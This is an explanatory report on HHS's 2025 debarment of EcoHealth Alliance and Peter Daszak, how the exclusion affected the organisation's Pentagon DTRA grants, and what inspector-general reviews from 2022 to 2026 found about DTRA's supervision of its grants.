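The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic interviewed Daszak in November 2023 and questioned him in public on 1 May 2024. That day, its Republican staff published a report recommending debarment and a criminal investigation. The Democratic staff's report concluded that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic but had engaged in "questionable professional conduct". *In time, history will judge that these hearings* (Mateus, 2025), a World Socialist Web Site interview, quotes Daszak calling the hearings "McCarthyite" and "anti-science". The Democrats defended EcoHealth on the origin of the virus but still faulted its conduct, which makes it hard to dismiss the whole case as partisan.

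HHS suspended EcoHealth two weeks after the hearing and proposed to debar it. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* of 15 May 2024 relies on award notices, letters between NIH and EcoHealth, the 2023 audit, and the computer logs, which NIH had supplied only days earlier. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS to Debar Dr. Peter Daszak, President of EcoHealth Alliance* (2024) credits the subcommittee's investigation with the suspension. The timing makes some influence likely, but the memorandum's list of 30 sources does not include the subcommittee's reports, which HHS added to the case later that year.

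A suspension requires only "adequate evidence" and lasts until the debarment case ends. HHS suspended Daszak separately on 21 May. The *Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) ties the suspension to his roles as EcoHealth's president and as leader of the Wuhan grant. EcoHealth and Daszak had 30 days to respond, but obtained an extension and replied on 22 July. On 19 September they proposed a settlement. HHS found that the proposal conflicted with the evidence and gave too little detail on how EcoHealth would supervise its grants. NIH formally recommended action against both EcoHealth and Daszak on 18 October, and HHS issued amended notices on 11 December.

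EcoHealth's board then dismissed Daszak, effective 6 January 2025. A week later, new lawyers for EcoHealth offered an independent monitor, stricter rules for subawards, and a promise not to conduct or fund any recombinant virus research, which combines genetic material from different viruses. HHS officials met with EcoHealth and its lawyers on 15 January and debarred the organization two days later.

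The HHS official who decided the case counted Daszak's dismissal in EcoHealth's favour, but gave it little weight because it followed years of warnings. The changes "came too late, so I do not believe in their authenticity", the official wrote. The delay was a reason to doubt EcoHealth's sincerity, but it didn't show that new leadership with a monitor would have failed. The official argued more convincingly that there had been no time to see whether the changes worked. EcoHealth also still maintained that NIH's system had locked it out.

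HHS debarred EcoHealth for five years, rather than the usual maximum of three, because of the seriousness of the conduct. It counted the term from the suspension, so the exclusion runs through 14 May 2029. HHS relied on section 180.800(d) of the federal debarment rules, a catch-all for any cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects an organisation's fitness to handle federal money. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) gives the same five-year term for Daszak.

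In that press release Comer, the committee's chairman, said HHS had acted because EcoHealth used public money for gain-of-function research in China, and named a laboratory incident as the most likely origin of COVID-19. In its memorandum on EcoHealth, HHS faulted the organization for failing to report results promptly, supervise its partner and answer questions truthfully. The memorandum makes no finding about the pandemic's origin and does not conclude that EcoHealth broke the 2014 pause.

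HHS mentioned the Pentagon in its reasoning only in connection with a spending restriction. It listed Congress's limit on defence money for EcoHealth's work in China as an aggravating factor. This was a weak basis, because the limit applied to future spending and contained no finding of misconduct. The rules also let HHS consider whether another agency had found similar wrongdoing, but HHS wrote that it did not have enough information to assess this.

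### What the exclusion meant for DTRA's grants

Under the government-wide rules in part 180 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, one department's exclusion applies throughout the executive branch, so DTRA did not need to bring its own case against EcoHealth. From 15 May 2024, DTRA could not give EcoHealth a new grant unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, approved an exception in writing.

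Section 180.415 lets an agency continue a grant that was already running when the exclusion began, or terminate it after a thorough review. Without an exception, the agency may not renew or extend the grant, except to allow more time at no extra cost. The rules therefore did not require DTRA to cut off any existing grants, and House Republicans went further than the rules when they announced that HHS had "cut off all funding".

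On 29 May 2024, Ernst (2024) wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, asking him to confirm that the Pentagon had suspended all its funding for EcoHealth, including subawards, and to list every active project. She also asked whether the Pentagon had access to all the data EcoHealth had collected or created with public money, including the genetic sequences of bat viruses, and requested a reply by 1 August. She cited testimony by Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, that the suspension applied to all federal funding.

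The request about data was sensible whether or not Ernst was right about Wuhan, because EcoHealth might soon close and it held samples and records that the government had paid for. DTRA should already have had some of this data, since the Rift Valley fever grant required EcoHealth to report on its samples every year.

A complete answer to Ernst would show what DTRA did with each grant. Short of that, the award records give a partial picture:

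- **Jordan.** The grant ended on 20 June 2024, five weeks after the suspension. In April 2025 HigherGov still showed the full $3.9 million as committed and the grant as complete. If DTRA had stopped the work early and taken back unspent money, the committed sum would normally have fallen, so the grant probably ran its course. The record does not give a reason for the end date or show how much of the money EcoHealth actually drew.
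- **South Africa.** The Rift Valley fever grant had about three months left. At roughly $83,000 a month, EcoHealth had around $250,000 still to draw.
- **Philippines.** This grant was the most exposed of the three, since it was due to run until December 2025 and had more than half its term left. DTRA could lawfully have let it continue, but EcoHealth was in no condition to finish the work as planned.

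The Tanzania and Liberia awards, both from 2020, may also have been active, since such grants can last five years. The Pentagon inspector general's June 2024 advisory does not show what happened to any of these grants, because it covers funding only through 2023. The rules would have allowed DTRA to pay all of them in full, and the Jordan record suggests that it paid at least one in full.

### The end of EcoHealth

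EcoHealth could not survive long without new federal awards. Grants from NIH and other US agencies made up almost 85% of its $16.4 million budget in 2024, according to the magazine Chemistry World. In April 2026, U.S. Right to Know's *Indictment of Fauci adviser shines new light* described EcoHealth as defunct. Daszak and former colleagues had launched a new nonprofit, Nature.Health.Global, in April 2025.

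Daszak has also sued EcoHealth and its board members. The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of him, reported his account of the final months. He says the board's chairman, the property investor Stephen Shapiro, made him dismiss most of the staff and then fired him on a hastily arranged video call without stating a cause. He also says EcoHealth owes him severance pay for 24 years of work. The board had told HHS that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. EcoHealth asked the court to dismiss the suit in April 2026.

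In April 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci at NIH, over an alleged scheme to evade public records requests about COVID-19 research grants. The requests, made from 2020 to 2022, sought his communications with the recipient of the Wuhan grant and its president. The indictment names neither, but CBS News reported that emails released by the House subcommittee point to EcoHealth as the recipient and to Daszak as the person prosecutors call "co-conspirator 1".

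Morens pleaded guilty on 18 August 2026 to conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the Associated Press's *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). The offence carries up to five years in prison, and sentencing was set for 12 November. The Bureau's *Former Senior Adviser in Fauci’s Institute Admits COVID-Records Conspiracy* describes an agreement to move discussions out of reach of records requests while Morens and others tried to get the terminated NIH grant restored. Prosecutors had not charged Daszak when Morens pleaded guilty.

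## What auditors found about the money and its supervision, 2022 to 2026

DTRA's inspector general reviewed the agency's grants to EcoHealth more than two years before HHS debarred the organization. The public record of that review includes faults by DTRA but none by EcoHealth.

### The 2022 review of EcoHealth's grants

The review, number 21-092, is dated 1 September 2022. The Department of War (DoW) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's Management of Grants* (2026) briefly summarizes it. That office is the Pentagon-wide inspector general, and "Department of War" has been the Defense Department's secondary title since September 2025.

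DTRA's inspectors looked at biological threat reduction grants to EcoHealth and found that the agency had no guidance for managing grants and no training for the grants officer's representatives. Nothing in the representatives' files showed that anyone had supervised the grants or assessed their risks after award. The inspectors told DTRA to write procedures for tracking performance and risk until a grant closed, and to start a training programme.

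The representative was the main safeguard on these grants, especially after March 2020, when DTRA gave up its yearly decision on whether to continue the Rift Valley fever project. A representative could have read every report and called EcoHealth each month without writing it down, but if the files had no evidence of supervision, DTRA could not show afterwards that the safeguard had worked.

The summary omits how many grants the inspectors examined and whether they checked EcoHealth's spending, so it is not evidence that EcoHealth did or did not misuse Pentagon money.

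DTRA awarded EcoHealth the Philippine grant, worth almost $3 million, a little over three months later. Critics of EcoHealth's continued funding mostly cited its troubles with NIH. They could have made a better argument by pointing out that DTRA awarded this grant just after learning from its own review that it could not document its supervision of EcoHealth.

### What the "no money to China" finding rests on

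Congress required the next review in Section 252 of the fiscal 2024 defence act, a provision that Ernst and Gallagher wrote. The Pentagon's inspector general had 180 days to trace ten years of defence spending and determine how much had reached Chinese government bodies, including the Wuhan institute, directly or indirectly. The review also had to cover spending on EcoHealth's work in China on research that the Chinese government supported, and on any research abroad that could have enhanced a dangerous pathogen.

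On 18 June 2024, a day before the deadline, the DoD Office of Inspector General published a management advisory, although the law's heading called the work an audit. The office's staff followed the general quality standards for inspectors general rather than the stricter auditing standards it applied to DTRA's grants two years later.

The auditors interviewed 120 officials from 21 defence organisations, corresponded with two more, and sent a questionnaire to seven, six of which completed it. They searched USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database, and pulled about 56,000 grants, contracts and subawards. They didn't have time to read them all, so they used keyword searches. Filtering for recipients in China produced three entries, none described as research.

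The DoD Office of Inspector General then looked up five awards on USAspending.gov whose recipients, according to the Army, had paid Chinese entities for research. The database did not show a Chinese recipient or place of work for any of them. Finding no such entry there is therefore very weak evidence that no money went to China.

The inspector general relied on DTRA for information about EcoHealth. The advisory's statement that none of the $46.7 million went to China or to enhancing pathogens reads like the inspector general's own conclusion. The accompanying press release, also titled *Review of DoD Funds Provided to People's Republic of China* (2024), is worded more carefully, stating that DTRA "self-identified" the 13 projects and "reported" that none of the money had gone to China.

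Yet the advisory also concludes that the full extent of Pentagon funding for Chinese laboratories is unknown. Both statements can be true because DTRA could account for the 13 projects it had listed, but nobody could account for every research award the Pentagon had made over ten years. Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that finding all the relevant awards would require reading the statement of work in each grant and contract, which they did not have the staff to do. The inspector general did not have time to do it either.

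Press accounts blurred the difference. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon does not know how much money went to Chinese labs* was right about the Pentagon as a whole, but its headline added "including Wuhan", which could lead readers to think that auditors had found payments of unknown size to that laboratory. They had found none. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Army had identified 12 grants for virus enhancement research in China or elsewhere. Only seven, worth $15.6 million, involved possible enhancement, and Army officials said even those did not necessarily make a virus more dangerous. One example was altering a virus to infect a rodent instead of a person. The other five were the ones with Chinese participants and did not involve enhancement. All 12 came from an Army medical research programme, not from DTRA.

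Subawards are the main weakness in DTRA's answer. Defence officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they see the intended subrecipients when an organisation applies for a grant, but are not required to track them after that. Subrecipients can change during the grant without any record at the agency. DTRA was therefore well placed to know how EcoHealth had planned to use the money, but less able to know every payment that followed.

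The $2.2 million that EcoHealth received through another DTRA grantee is the hardest part to check. EcoHealth had also been a subrecipient of the USAID money that went to Wuhan unreported. DTRA's own inspectors had found no evidence of oversight in the agency's files. The agency also had an obvious interest in the answer, which came a month after HHS suspended EcoHealth.

However, the projects were surveys and training in other countries, and a substantial Chinese component would have been hard to hide in their budgets and work plans. The finding is strong evidence that DTRA did not agree to fund work in China. It is weaker evidence that no partner ever paid a Chinese laboratory a small sum, for example to test samples, although nobody has produced any sign of such a payment. The advisory does not say that anyone read all the statements of work and traced all the subawards, which would have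 been feasible for thirteen projects.

The finding that none of the money paid for enhancing pathogens rests partly on officials' statements about their own work. They told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they regarded enhancement as offensive biological work and outside the department's mission, and the office's staff found nothing to contradict them. The staff also found no agreed list of pathogens with pandemic potential, which matters less for EcoHealth's field surveys than for the Army's laboratory projects.

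### Three years without a fix

DTRA's inspector general examined grants again in 2025, this time across the agency. Its report 25-022, dated 30 July, found that DTRA still had no established policies for grants, that representatives' files were incomplete, and that representatives were not meeting reporting requirements. According to the DoW Office of Inspector General, DTRA had not fully implemented any of the 2022 recommendations.

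DTRA may have made some progress on the 2022 recommendations, but the core ones, agency-wide procedures and proper training, were among those unfinished. Federal regulations already required DTRA to have internal procedures for grants and to name an official responsible for them. In December 2025 the agency's director of acquisition, contracts and logistics told Pentagon auditors that DTRA did not know why it had not carried out the recommendations.

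DTRA's own inspectors reviewed its EcoHealth grants in September 2022 and called for changes. DTRA continued to manage the grants but had completed none of those changes by May 2024, when EcoHealth was suspended and lost its eligibility for grants.

In the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025), the acting director, Major General Lyle Drew, announced a second consecutive clean opinion from its outside auditors, Kearney & Company. A clean opinion means that the financial statements as a whole are fairly presented. It does not establish that grantees did the work. The auditors also reported material weaknesses, or serious gaps in financial controls, in how the agency handled its unpaid bills and monitored the money it had committed.

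### The 2026 audit

The Pentagon's inspector general had meanwhile begun its own audit. Malone (2025) announced it on 19 May 2025 in a memorandum, *Audit of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's Management of Grants*. The stated aim was to check whether DTRA managed grants according to their terms, and the memorandum did not mention EcoHealth.

The DoW Office of Inspector General audited the 62 grants above $1.7 million among the 95 that DTRA awarded in fiscal years 2021 through 2023. Its auditors listed the financial, performance and technical reports that each grantee owed DTRA by the day the audit was announced, then asked DTRA for the reports and proof of when they had arrived. The office concluded that DTRA had not effectively managed 54 of the 62 grants, which accounted for $191.6 million of the $232.8 million audited.

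| What DTRA's records showed | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of the faults below | 30 | $100.2 million |
| Late reports only | 16 | $66.2 million |
| Missing reports only | 4 | $12.9 million |
| No proof of when reports arrived | 4 | $12.3 million |
| None of these faults | 8 | $41.2 million |

One $2.4 million grant required 17 reports. Four were late, one by 371 days. Six were missing, and there was no evidence of when another five arrived. On another grant, four of five reports were late, by up to 467 days.

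These figures measure DTRA's paperwork and can make a grantee look worse than it was. When the auditors contacted the holder of a $2 million grant with two missing reports, it produced evidence that it had sent both on time, but DTRA had not kept them. Some representatives also wrongly believed that they could extend deadlines themselves, so some of the "late" reports may have had informal permission. The audit sets no minimum for how late a report had to be to count as late. It does not assess the quality of the research or whether grantees spent the money properly, but it shows that DTRA was poorly placed to know either for most of these grants.

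The auditors attributed the faults to the same gaps that DTRA's inspectors had described in 2022. The agency's written procedures covered invoices and unspent money but not missing reports. Training was informal, and each directorate managed its grants differently. The DoW Office of Inspector General found that representatives did not follow up on missing reports until the auditors asked for them. NIH had also failed to follow up on EcoHealth's overdue report.

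The auditors chose grants by size and not at random, so their results, including the 87% fault rate, cannot be projected onto DTRA's other grants. At least 54 of the 95 grants from those three years, or 57%, had one of these faults, even if none of the 33 unchecked grants did.

The auditors chose which grants to examine using a Pentagon database that valued the 62 at $271.3 million, which was $38.5 million too high. One completed grant they examined was worth only $799,446 according to the award documents, well below the cut-off, and was presumably selected because the database overstated its value. These errors affected which grants the auditors examined but not their findings, which they based on the original documents.

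The Philippine grant appears to meet the criteria. DTRA awarded it in December 2022, in fiscal 2023, and it was worth nearly $3 million. But the DoW Office of Inspector General did not publish the full list of 62 grants, and the audit names EcoHealth only in its summary of the 2022 review, so it is unknown whether the Philippine grant was among the 54 or the eight. Most of EcoHealth's other large grants were too old for the sample. DTRA signed the Jordan award on 29 September 2020, two days before the sample's first fiscal year began.

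The auditors also found that DTRA had not sent final technical reports to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's central store of research results, although its own grant terms required this. Eleven of the 62 grants, worth $36.1 million, had finished, and DTRA had received a report for each but sent none to the center. Officials told the auditors they had not known about the rule. DTRA sent all 11 reports after the auditors raised the matter, between 120 and 1,337 days after receiving them. The longest delay was for a study of how to monitor soldiers' psychological readiness on the battlefield.

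The DoW Office of Inspector General thought it highly likely that the problem extended beyond the sample. This could partly explain why so little information is available about EcoHealth's surveys. DTRA may have received final reports on the Western Asian bats or the South African sheep without passing them on, in which case even other Pentagon scientists could not have found them where such reports are usually kept.

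### DTRA's promises

DTRA agreed with all four of the auditors' recommendations and began to act before the audit was published. A memorandum of 15 December 2025 required grants officer's representatives to complete yearly training, including four courses on managing grants. According to the memorandum, the agency was also developing an automated tool to keep documents and track deadlines. On 20 February 2026, DTRA put its contracts department in charge of grants, and the department set up a Grants Program Office. The auditors closed the recommendation to name a responsible official.

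The other three recommendations remained open when the audit appeared on 15 May 2026. The DoW Office of Inspector General calls them "resolved", meaning that DTRA had agreed to remedies but had not yet completed them. DTRA promised comprehensive written procedures and a training plan by 31 August 2026. The auditors wanted the procedures to include suspension or debarment for grantees that fail to report properly. DTRA was also due to check its other completed grants and send any missing final reports to the research repository by 30 September. That check should include EcoHealth's finished projects.

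Both deadlines have passed, and neither DTRA nor the inspector general appears to have announced whether the agency met them. The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) listed no new publications on DTRA's grants from 24 August to 14 September. The inspector general can close a recommendation without publishing a new report, so the lack of one is not evidence that DTRA missed its deadlines. But DTRA left the 2022 recommendations unfinished for almost three years, which is a good reason not to assume it met them.
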